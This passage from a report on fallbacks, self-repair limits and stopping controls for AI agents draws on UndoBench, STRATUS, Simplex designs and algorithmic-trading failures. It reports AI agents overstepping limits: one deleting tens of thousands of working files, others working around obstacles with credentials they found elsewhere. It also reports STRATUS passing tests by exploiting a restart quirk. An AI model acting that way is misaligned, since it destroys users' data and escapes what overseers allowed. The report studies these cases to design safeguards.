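Other deletions are simply mistakes made while doing the assigned work. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that in September a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild a test copy of his files. The copy contained 614 folders that were pointers to his working files. While clearing it out, the agent followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files, including 48,218 from the working environment.

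The agent had permission to delete the test copy but misjudged what was inside it. A clean-up tool that did not follow pointers would have prevented the damage. In the PocketOS case, deletion was not part of the task, so the remedy is to restrict what an agent may do when it meets an obstacle.

Abdelwahab argues that a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. He gives no figures, and Railway had an interest in drawing attention to the agent's behaviour. Claude Code did the opposite in the September case. It began its message to the developer by telling him to stop and read, and said it had broken something.

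In the Amazon and PocketOS cases, and in the forum post, the reported trigger was an obstacle, not an earlier mistake by the agent. Each agent apparently tried to remove the obstacle and carry on. A driving system performing the fallback, by contrast, can only bring the car to a stop. If the PocketOS agent had followed that rule, it would have left the mismatched credentials alone and alerted someone.

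### What UndoBench measures

Incident reports cannot show how often repairs go wrong, because successful repairs are rarely reported. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured recovery under controlled conditions by running each task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault. Comparing the two runs distinguishes between agents that cannot recover and agents that cannot do the task even without a fault.

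Their main measure is the share of normally successful pairs in which the agent also succeeded despite the fault:

recovery rate = pairs in which both runs succeeded ÷ pairs in which the normal run succeeded

The main experiment covered 12 tasks, two small Llama models and 2,880 pairs of normal and faulty runs. In each faulty run, an action was completed but its reply never arrived, which may also have happened with refund 121. The agents succeeded in 2,406 normal runs (83.5%) and recovered in 1,124 of the matching faulty runs (46.7%). With a harness that repeated failed calls, 53% of the faulty runs produced a duplicate.

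With the same simple retries, the newer models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 still recovered in only 21.1% and 21.9% of cases, although each completed roughly 80% of the normal runs. These rates are imprecise because there were only 12 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's recovery rate runs from about 3% to 44%, so the results do not establish that newer models are worse at recovering.

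The timing of the fault made a large difference. Sah and colleagues tested three timings on four tasks with several steps, using the two newer models:

| When the fault occurred | Simple retry | Retry with idempotency keys | Check, then retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anything changed | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, with the reply lost | 43% | 46% | 75% |

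The middle row most closely resembles a half-finished repair. Checking first allowed the agent to recover only in the cloud-deployment task, where the check showed that the new service already existed and the agent could go on to redirect traffic. In the Git task, a leftover lock file blocked every further command. In a storage task, the check could not detect a partial upload, so the agent uploaded the data again. An agent therefore needs both a way to see the half-finished state and a permitted action that can fix it.

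Changing the services helped far more than changing the model. In the main experiment, only three of the 12 tasks used services that recognised idempotency keys. When Sah and colleagues added this ability to the services in all 12, the newer models recovered after a lost reply 97% of the time, with no duplicates.

These UndoBench figures are weaker evidence of an agent's judgement than they appear, because the harness's retry rules determined part of the response. UndoBench also introduced only one fault per run and did not test faults during a compensation. Perera and colleagues describe a test of judgement by Wang and colleagues, in which a tool failed and the model had to find another. All the models struggled, even though the tools only looked up information and could do no damage.

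### Bounded repair in STRATUS

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a system of agents that repairs faults in cloud services without human help. It lets a language model experiment with repairs but limits the damage. One agent detects a fault and another diagnoses it, and neither may change anything. A third agent then attempts a repair:

1. It takes sole control of changes, so that no other agent can interfere.
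2. It records the current state as a checkpoint.
3. It runs its planned commands, up to a limit of 20.
4. It compares how bad the system's condition is now with how bad it was at the checkpoint. If the condition is the same or better, the changes stay.
5. If the condition is worse, an undo program reverses the commands in order, starting with the latest.

The system can retry up to nine times. Its undo program works through a list of recorded actions without making any judgements, so a misunderstanding that spoiled the repair cannot also spoil the rollback.

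The comparison uses a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × lost capacity

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of problem counts, and a complete crash has infinite severity. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a software upgrade raises the severity score from 15 to 22 while some servers are off, then lowers it to 11, so the changes stay. In another, a faulty version raises the score from 15 to 30, so the undo program restores the state that scored 15.

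No sequence of attempts can therefore leave the score higher than it was at the start, because the system undoes any repair that raises the score, which returns it to its previous value. This guarantee depends on the undo working perfectly, so STRATUS refuses any action that cannot be reversed or replaces it with one that can. For example, when the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup disk instead. Under this rule, it would not let an agent send a refund or an email.

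Chen and colleagues tested the value of undoing failed attempts on 13 simulated faults, using GPT-4o:

| Version | Faults repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Several attempts, without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Several attempts, with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Retrying from the state left by a failed repair barely helped, which supports the worry that agents make their own problems worse. But the sample is small, and GPT-4o is far behind current models, which may need fewer attempts.

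STRATUS repaired nine of a second set of 18 faults, but in eight problems it exploited a quirk in the test. The simulated fault disappeared when a failing component restarted, so restarting the components one by one was enough. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work on real faults that persist after a restart, such as a wrong setting.

There is little evidence from real use. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found only one study of agent applications in production, not counting agents that operate cloud systems.

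### What the severity score can miss

The score measures the health of the service, not the value of its data. An empty database can answer every query promptly and raise no alerts, so the score might even improve if a repair replaced a full database with an empty one. STRATUS's ban on irreversible actions should prevent an outright deletion, but Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may not recognise every destructive command.

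Adding different problems into a single score can also make a bad trade-off look like an improvement. Suppose an alert adds 1 to the score and a broken service agreement adds 2. A repair that clears three alerts but breaks one agreement lowers the score by 1, so the system keeps the repair, even if the agreement was with a hospital. A repair that switched off a program that raises alerts would also lower the score.

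Some damage appears only after the system has decided to keep the changes. A wrong setting in a program that runs at midnight will not affect a score taken at noon. Effects outside the system may never show up in the score. If the refund agent paid a customer twice, every server would still be working normally, so a useful score would have to compare the payment processor's records with a list of customers that someone other than the agent had checked.

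Kang and colleagues also object that people can examine STRATUS's rollback only after the action. Their own system, POLAR, works out beforehand how the action might be reversed. The two methods could be combined, since a plausible reversal may still fail when the system tries it.

### When self-repair is defensible

The incidents and experiments suggest that an agent should attempt its own repair only under these conditions:

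1. There is good reason to think that the cause lies outside the agent's understanding of the task, such as a lost connection.
2. Someone has authorised this kind of repair, and the agent's credentials allow nothing broader.
3. Each step is reversible, or it belongs to the approved task and is safe to repeat. The agent cannot delete the copies needed for a rollback.
4. The length and number of attempts are limited.
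5. A separate program decides whether to keep the result, using a measure of whatever the repair could harm. (In STRATUS, the repairing agent applies the rule itself.)
6. If the attempts fail, a simple program that does not use the model can still bring the task to a safe stopping state.

The first condition can relax for steps that change nothing or only prevent harm. For the refund agent, the rules might look like this:

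| Proposed repair | Cause unknown | Cause was a lost connection |
|---|---|---|
| Look up refund 121 | Allow | Allow |
| Withdraw the 200 emails | Allow, if someone can reschedule them | Allow, if someone can reschedule them |
| Send refund 121 again with its original key | Wait | Allow while the key is valid |
| Reclaim the first 120 refunds | Ask a person | Ask a person |
| Use a credential found elsewhere | Refuse | Refuse |

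The agent has to wait until the cause is known before resending refund 121, because the key prevents a second payment but not a payment to the wrong person. If the agent was using last year's list, customer 121 may not be owed anything.

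## Operations that have to continue when the agent fails

The refund agent can stop because a refund that arrives a day late does little harm. Other agents do work that has to continue. If an agent that adds servers to an online shop as traffic grows stops, the shop keeps running only until the existing servers are full. A trading agent with open positions can still lose money after it stops, because prices keep moving.

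Engineers call a system fail-safe if it stops harmlessly when something breaks, and fail-operational if it keeps an essential function running despite the fault. An aircraft's flight controls must be fail-operational because the aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. A system in degraded operation keeps running but does less, for example by working more slowly or handling only urgent cases.

### The harm of no action and the harm of wrong action

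The right design depends on how much harm builds up if nobody does the work, compared with the harm if the system carries on and gets it wrong:

| Task | Harm if nothing happens | Harm if the action is wrong | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund customers | Small for the first few days | $40 per wrong payment, hard to recover | Stop |
| Add servers | None at first, then the shop fails | The cost of unneeded servers | Continue with a simple rule |
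| Remove servers | The cost of unneeded servers | The shop fails | Stop |
| Prioritise emergency patients | Serious within minutes | Serious within minutes | Hand over to staff who are ready |

When an agent that adds and removes servers fails, its fallback should add servers readily and remove none. Suppose an unneeded server costs $1 an hour and an overloaded shop loses $500 a minute in sales. One minute of overload then costs as much as running fifty unneeded servers for ten hours.

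Whether stopping is safe can also depend on how long the stop lasts. Stopping the refund agent is harmless on the first day, but not if the refunds are still unpaid a month later.

### Shutting down in a set order

Engineers sometimes have to design how a chemical plant stops, because an abrupt halt can cause the accident it was meant to prevent, such as a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas. Perez describes the layers of protection engineers build instead. Operators respond to an alarm. If a measurement still crosses a set threshold, an automatic system closes valves and brings the plant to a defined safe state. If that fails too, relief valves and physical containment limit the damage. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also sends the plant towards its safe state.

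For the server agent, a shutdown sequence might be:

1. Block the agent from removing servers.
2. Start a simple fixed rule, and confirm that it can read the shop's traffic and add a server.
3. Withdraw the agent's control over the number of servers.
4. End the agent's processes.

Taking the third step before the second, or killing the agent immediately (the equivalent of a category 0 stop), would leave capacity uncontrolled while the rule started up.

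The shutdown system can itself be a weak point. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and they found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

A stopped system may also depend on something that is still running. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The hand brakes could not hold the train alone, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. Firefighters shut the locomotive down after it caught fire. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Before stopping an agent, a company should check what depends on the agent running. If the server agent also renews the shop's security certificate, the certificate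 could expire weeks after the stop and make the website unreachable.

### The timing condition

A fallback works only if it takes effect before the harm begins:

time to detect + time to switch + time to reach the fallback < time until harm begins

Suppose the shop's agent crashes when there is enough spare capacity for 12 minutes of growth. A heartbeat monitor detects the crash after 30 seconds. Switching to the fixed rule takes 60 seconds, while an engineer needs 15 minutes to log in and take over. In either case, new servers then take three minutes to start.

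| | Fixed rule | Human engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 0.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Switch | 1 minute | 15 minutes |
| Start new servers | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Total | 4.5 minutes | 18.5 minutes |
| Compared with 12 minutes | 7.5 minutes to spare | 6.5 minutes too late |

The engineer will respond too late, however skilled they are, so a fixed rule keeps the shop running until they can take over.

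The company could also keep more spare capacity so that it lasts longer. If traffic grows by 100 requests per second every minute, 12 minutes of growth uses 1,200 requests per second of spare capacity. Waiting 18.5 minutes for the engineer would require 1,850, or 54% more. But if a sale makes traffic grow three times as fast, the original reserve lasts only four minutes, and even the fixed rule is too late. The company therefore has to base its calculation on the fastest plausible growth and the smallest reserve the agent ever leaves.

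Detection will take longer than 30 seconds if the agent is still sending heartbeats but making bad decisions. The fixed rule needs four minutes after detection, so the monitor has to detect the failure within eight minutes.

Switching to a fallback can be much faster than getting it to work. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. People might halt the agent in minutes, but the plants would need days to recover, so the country would need another source of water in the meantime.

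### A simple controller behind a complex one

The fixed rule is an example of the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, thoroughly checked controller stands by to take over from a complex one that engineers cannot fully check. A decision module switches control between them.

The computer scientist Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with two programs for sorting a list. Engineers can prove that the slow one is correct, but not the fast one. They can still use the fast one safely:

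1. The fast program can rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or alter any.
2. A checker goes through the result to confirm that it is in order.
3. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list.

The final list is always correct. This works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it.

A command to a machine is harder to check, because people may not know the correct command. Simplex instead checks whether the system would stay in a condition that the simple controller can handle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one version of this test. The decision module works out what could happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the simple controller then took over. If the system could reach an unacceptable state at any point, the module immediately switches to the simple controller.

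Suppose the shop's decision module runs this test every minute, and the agent proposes removing servers until only five minutes of spare capacity remain. By the next test only four minutes would be left, but the fallback needs 4.5, so the module rejects the proposal. It would accept one that left eight minutes. The module can make both decisions without checking whether the agent's traffic forecast is right.

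Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which engineers understood well after more than 25 years of use. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. The secondary controller may be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground, in which the safety controller performs a single predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

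Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify: faults in the complex part must not corrupt the simple part, the simple part must run on time, and it must work correctly despite the expected faults. For the shop, this means the agent must not be able to edit the fixed rule or use up the computing power the rule needs. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the agent and the rule run on the same machine, the shop loses both when that machine fails.

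*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a decision module that can return control to the complex controller once the system is safe and stable. This is risky for an agent, because the shop can be stable under the fixed rule while the agent is still broken. Control should therefore not return to the agent automatically, just as it does not after a minimal risk manoeuvre.

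*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex for physical systems that use large AI models, because engineers cannot yet fully verify such systems. But Simplex is a poor fit for many office tasks. A program can check a number such as spare capacity, but it has no comparable measure for an agent that answers complaints. The simple controller for that agent might only acknowledge each complaint and queue it for staff.

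### Why a second copy of the model is a weak backup

A company might prefer to keep a second copy of the agent on standby, because that copy can do the whole job if the first copy's machine breaks. But if the first copy misread an unusual traffic pattern, the second will probably misread it too.

Models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as their abilities improve. Shared mistakes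 make a second model less useful as both a backup and a checker. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, partly because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters have errors of similar size and a correlation of r between each pair, averaging their forecasts removes 2(1 − r)/3 of the variance, a measure of how widely the errors spread. That is 15% of the variance at a correlation of 0.77, compared with 53% at 0.2.

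Two studies tested whether voting among several AI-written programs can correct individual programs' errors. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used twelve models and 224 problems. Combining five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. That share fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

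In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers worked separately on the same task and their programs often failed on the same inputs. This time coding agents wrote the programs, and 48 of these programs passed an entry test. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake, even though different agents had written them in different programming languages.

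Ron and colleagues still consider voting useful, because it cut the average number of failures from 387 per program to 131 per group of three. But one very bad program caused more than half of all failures, and the other two members of a group could usually outvote it. At the 95th percentile, voting made almost no difference, with 429 failures for single programs and 419 for groups. Voting protected well against one bad program but poorly against a mistake that most of the group shared.

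Choosing models that differ from each other helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models write by how well a compression program could shrink their answers together. Groups of five models chosen for diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The size of the effect for a working agent is uncertain because Tieman and Markou did not test agents that use tools, and the other studies also used questions or self-contained programs.

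The best backup depends on what has failed:

| Failure | Second copy of the same model | Another company's model | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's machine breaks | Works if it runs elsewhere | Works if it runs elsewhere | Works if it runs elsewhere |
| The model's provider is down | Fails | Usually works | Works |
| The model misjudges the situation | Probably fails | May fail too | Works if the rule suits the situation |
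| The traffic data are wrong | Fails | Probably fails | Works only with separate data |

### Outages at the model providers

Switching providers during an outage usually works, but it may not when several providers have problems at once. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at overlapping times. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure issue, and Grok's developer an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. Nobody has confirmed a common cause, although the Memphis outage also affected other companies that use the centre. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) notes that outages are common, but that simultaneous failures of all three services are unusual.

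AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, part of its advice on running agents, recommends switching automatically to another model and telling users if quality drops. Its example switches from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3 Haiku. Both are Anthropic models, and the September outage affected several Claude models at once, so a backup from the same company might have failed too.

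A model can also become unavailable for legal reasons. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July, nearly three weeks later, and a fallback designed for a three-hour outage may not last that long.

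Disruptions seem to have become more common. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports an analysis by Ookla, which counted the days on which user complaints about an AI app exceeded ten times that app's median. Across four apps, the count rose from six days in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. But the median covers the whole period, so an app that gained many users would pass the threshold more often towards the end even if it had not become less reliable.

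### Falling back on people

If no automatic backup works, people have to do the job. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends written emergency instructions for every critical process, with a clear trigger for using them. One of its sample triggers is an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes. By then, the online shop's servers would have been overloaded for three minutes. A company therefore has to use the timing condition to set its triggers.

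AWS warns against storing the instructions on a system that depends on the failed agent and advises keeping offline copies. It also recommends that staff talk through the procedure every three months and carry it out in a test environment twice a year.

Instructions are of little use if nobody can follow them. Once an agent takes over a job, the company may move or dismiss the people who used to do it, and those who remain get less practice. AWS warns against procedures that only one or two people can perform, but it gives no figures on how quickly staff lose their skills. Even staff who do a job every day can misjudge an emergency. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, operators blamed high-pressure alarms on a long-standing problem. The cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

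There may also be too few people left to take over the agent's work. Suppose an agent handles 600 customer requests a day and a person needs ten minutes for each. Replacing the agent would take 100 hours of work a day, or about 13 people on eight-hour shifts. If the company has kept three, they can handle 144 requests a day, and somebody should decide in advance which ones come first.

Perez proposes a legal duty along these lines for hospitals, banks and utilities. When their AI systems are interrupted, they would have to maintain a defined minimum service, such as prioritising patients, authorising payments or supplying water. He found no existing law that requires this. Each sector would set its own minimum. A company could run a drill to find out whether its three remaining employees can handle 144 requests a day.

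## Stopping rules in algorithmic trading

Since 2011, US law has required brokers to control the orders that automated systems send to the market. EU law requires trading firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. The trading industry therefore has more than a decade of experience with mandatory stopping controls for fast-acting software.

Most stopping controls in algorithmic trading act on a firm's orders, but its losses come from its positions. An order is an instruction to buy or sell. It may rest at an exchange until another trader accepts it, and the firm can usually cancel it before then. Once the order executes, the firm has a position. A firm that owns shares is "long" and loses money if the price falls, while a firm that has sold shares it doesn't own is "short" and loses money if the price rises.

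### Knight Capital

The US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software fault on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's router took customers' "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges to fill them. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the router and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012 it wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. The failure then unfolded in five steps:

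1. In late July, a technician copied the new code to the router's servers but missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.
2. On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
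3. After the opening, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the parent orders as complete, but the router did not receive this information.
4. Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which switched on Power Peg there too.
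5. After about 45 minutes, Knight stopped the orders.

By then, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight was long by about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short by about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

Removing recently installed code is often sensible when a new fault appears, but Knight's staff did not yet know which code was responsible. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders without a diagnosis. The SEC found that Knight had given its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

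Knight also had a limit that could have ended the episode early. The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block orders. At the average rate of $148 million a minute, the positions would have reached the limit in less than a second. Instead of an automatic block, Knight relied on people watching a screen that did not show the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

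The previous October, one of Knight's trading desks had accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### The US market access rule

The rule Knight broke, Rule 15c3-5, requires checks before an order reaches the market. A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block apparent duplicates, orders with abnormal prices or sizes, and orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit. If a client with a $10 million limit has already used $9.8 million and sends an order for $500,000, the broker's system should reject it, even though the order would be acceptable on its own.

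The rule also covers brokers that let clients send orders directly to an exchange, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*. The broker must control the checks, so a client whose software is malfunctioning cannot raise its own limit. However, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, a broker may hand specific regulatory checks to a client if that client is itself a broker, is better placed to perform them, and is not trading for its own account.

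The rule had applied to Knight for about a year when the router failed. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the rule after listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended, but it had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A legal duty to have suitable controls is therefore of limited use if a firm checks only the controls it already has.

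The SEC may soon amend the text of Rule 15c3-5. Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the SEC proposed removing two other trading rules, with comments due by 17 August. Morrison Foerster (2026) lists Rule 15c3-5 among the provisions that would need "conforming amendments" because they refer to those rules. Such amendments would update cross-references and leave the checks on orders in place.

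### The EU's kill function

The EU regulates automated trading under MiFID II, its main law on investment markets. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, sets out the detailed requirements. Article 12 requires firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges they use. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order, which lets them cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

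Article 12 covers only cancelling orders. A faulty algorithm could send new ones a moment later, so the firm also has to shut it down. Article 14 requires firms to be able to do this without disrupting the market, and to have other arrangements for managing any remaining orders and positions. It sets no deadline for closing those positions.

RTS 6 also requires several controls that can act before anyone uses the kill function:

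- Limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and on the number of messages a firm sends.
- A throttle that disables the trading system after a set number of repeated executions. Only a designated member of staff can switch the system back on.
- Alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor the trading.
- Continuous monitoring of the firm's exposure, and checks of its own records against those of exchanges and brokers.

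As in the US, a firm that gives clients direct access to an exchange must run its own checks on their orders, and only that firm may set the limits.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, advises firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, because a looping algorithm can exceed the parent order's size without sending any single large order. Knight's fault was similar. Its trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of each order would probably not have stopped them.

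ESMA also expects a firm that uses another company's trading software to be able to suspend that software without the company's consent. It notes that some firms now use generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional software turns into orders, often with no human involved. Firms should account for the full range of possible signals when they set their limits. The checks can stay the same because they apply to the order, whatever reasoning led to it.

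### Cancel-on-disconnect

A firm whose systems have crashed may be unable to use its own kill function. Many exchanges therefore offer cancel-on-disconnect, which withdraws a firm's orders when its connection fails. CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* describes the version used by CME, a large US derivatives exchange operator:

1. If the exchange receives no message for longer than an interval the firm has chosen, it sends a test request.
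2. If it receives nothing by the end of another interval, it closes the connection.
3. It then tries to cancel the firm's resting orders.

With a 30-second interval, the orders could remain live for about a minute after a crash. CME does not cancel orders that the firm has marked to stay open until a given date or until the firm cancels them, so these can remain live longer. It also does not cancel orders after a normal logout or when a backup connection takes over. When the market does not allow cancellations, CME's attempt to cancel fails and the firm has to cancel the orders later. Cboe's *Session Disconnect for Holidays* describes a similar gap at another exchange operator.

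Cancel-on-disconnect also does not stop a system that malfunctions while still connected. Knight's router was sending orders throughout the incident, so its connections would have appeared normal. CME's staff can cut off a disruptive connection, but according to CME Group's *About the Global Command Center (GCC)*, the firm's existing orders then stay active unless the firm has enabled cancel-on-disconnect. CME now enables it by default for new connection identities.

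A firm may also have several connections to an exchange, so stopping one can leave the others trading. FX News Group's *CME Group to introduce new MQP Session Linking functionality* reports that CME plans to let firms link their connections for trading options on futures, starting in the second quarter of 2026. If one connection triggered a protection limit, CME would cancel the firm's resting quotes on all the linked connections and reject new quotes.

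### Cancelling orders does not close positions

Each control stops something different:

| Control | What it stops | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Check on each order | An order with an abnormal price or size, or a duplicate | Many small orders that each pass the check |
| Credit or capital limit | Further orders that would exceed the limit | Positions below the limit |
| Execution throttle | A strategy that repeats too often | Resting orders and positions |
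| Kill function | Unexecuted orders | Positions, and an algorithm that is still running |
| Cancel-on-disconnect | Most resting orders after a lost connection | Positions, some long-lasting orders and any system still connected |

None of these controls closes a position, and some can create an unwanted one by stopping a trade halfway. Suppose a trading agent buys 10,000 shares at $50 on one exchange because a buyer on another is offering $50.02. It then sends an order to sell the shares, which would earn $200. Before the sale executes, someone uses the kill function, which cancels the order. The firm now owns $500,000 of shares it never intended to keep. If the price falls to $49, the firm loses $10,000.

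The price might rise instead, but the stop has still replaced a small, fairly safe profit with a bet on the share price. Whether a stop exposes the firm to a loss depends on when it arrives, because a stop before the purchase or after the sale would have left the firm with no position.

A better stop would block orders that increase the firm's exposure and allow those that reduce it. It would allow the sale of 10,000 shares but block a sale of 20,000, which would replace the long position with an equally large short one. The control would need to take the position's size from the exchange's records, since the failed system's own count may be wrong, as it was in Knight's router.

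Closing a position can also be expensive, because selling a large holding quickly pushes the price down. Knight's eventual loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion in positions it held when the orders stopped. A firm may do better to sell gradually or buy something that offsets the risk, but both require a working system or a skilled trader.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, a UK financial regulator, describes how Citigroup's London trading firm lost money in May 2018 by buying shares without making the matching sale. A client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted it. The first part, for 2 million shares, went through and pushed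 up the closing price. Staff discovered the rejected sale only after the auction had closed. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

The exchange's limit had stopped both orders, which left no position. The loss came from restarting only one. Citigroup's monitoring system did not show that the two orders belonged together, so the staff handling the rejections could not easily tell.

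### Later failures at a firm with controls

Citigroup had a much larger failure on 2 May 2022. By then it had many of the controls that Knight had lacked. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's financial conduct regulator, explains that a trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the figure into the field for quantity instead of value. This created an order for $444 billion:

| What happened to the order | Amount |
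|---|---|
| Blocked before trading began | $255 billion |
| Suspended during trading | $163 billion |
| Still available to sell when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | $1.4 billion |

The controls stopped most of the order, but Citigroup still sold about 24 times the intended amount and lost $48 million. European share prices fell sharply for a few minutes. The damage could have been greater, but the trader had chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the day, which left time to discover the mistake.

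Several weaknesses allowed the remaining sales:

- The system displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible. The trader could override most of them without scrolling down.
- The trader checked a field that should have shown the order's value. A data feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale.
- The New York desk had a limit on the total value of such an order, which traders could not override. London did not, although New York had introduced its limit nine years earlier.
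- Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% early in the pandemic and never reviewed it.

The monitoring teams did not catch the error. One was covering for absent colleagues and did not escalate 284 alerts, even as its staff phoned around the firm to ask why the market had fallen. Another sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had noticed the problem and cancelled the order. The two regulators fined Citigroup about £61.6 million in total.

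A year earlier, a control at the same firm had failed without anyone noticing. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, staff had asked engineers to switch off some checks that another system already performed, but a software bug also switched off the check for duplicate orders. In May 2021 an algorithm began sending about 600 orders a second for a single share, and had generated more than a million by the time staff stopped it. The exchange spotted the problem first. Citigroup's own monitors received no alerts because those alerts came from the disabled check. A monitor should therefore count orders independently of the controls it watches.

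Enforcement cases are a biased sample because regulators rarely publish a notice when a limit blocks a bad order and nothing else happens. Wider reviews suggest controls are common but uneven. After the 2022 crash, ESMA and national regulators examined checks on orders across the EU. They found that most firms had them, but practices often differed and were "not always robust". Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports similar results from a UK review of ten trading firms. Most understood their duties, but the review found shortcomings in governance, testing and deployment.

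### Which software tasks resemble trading

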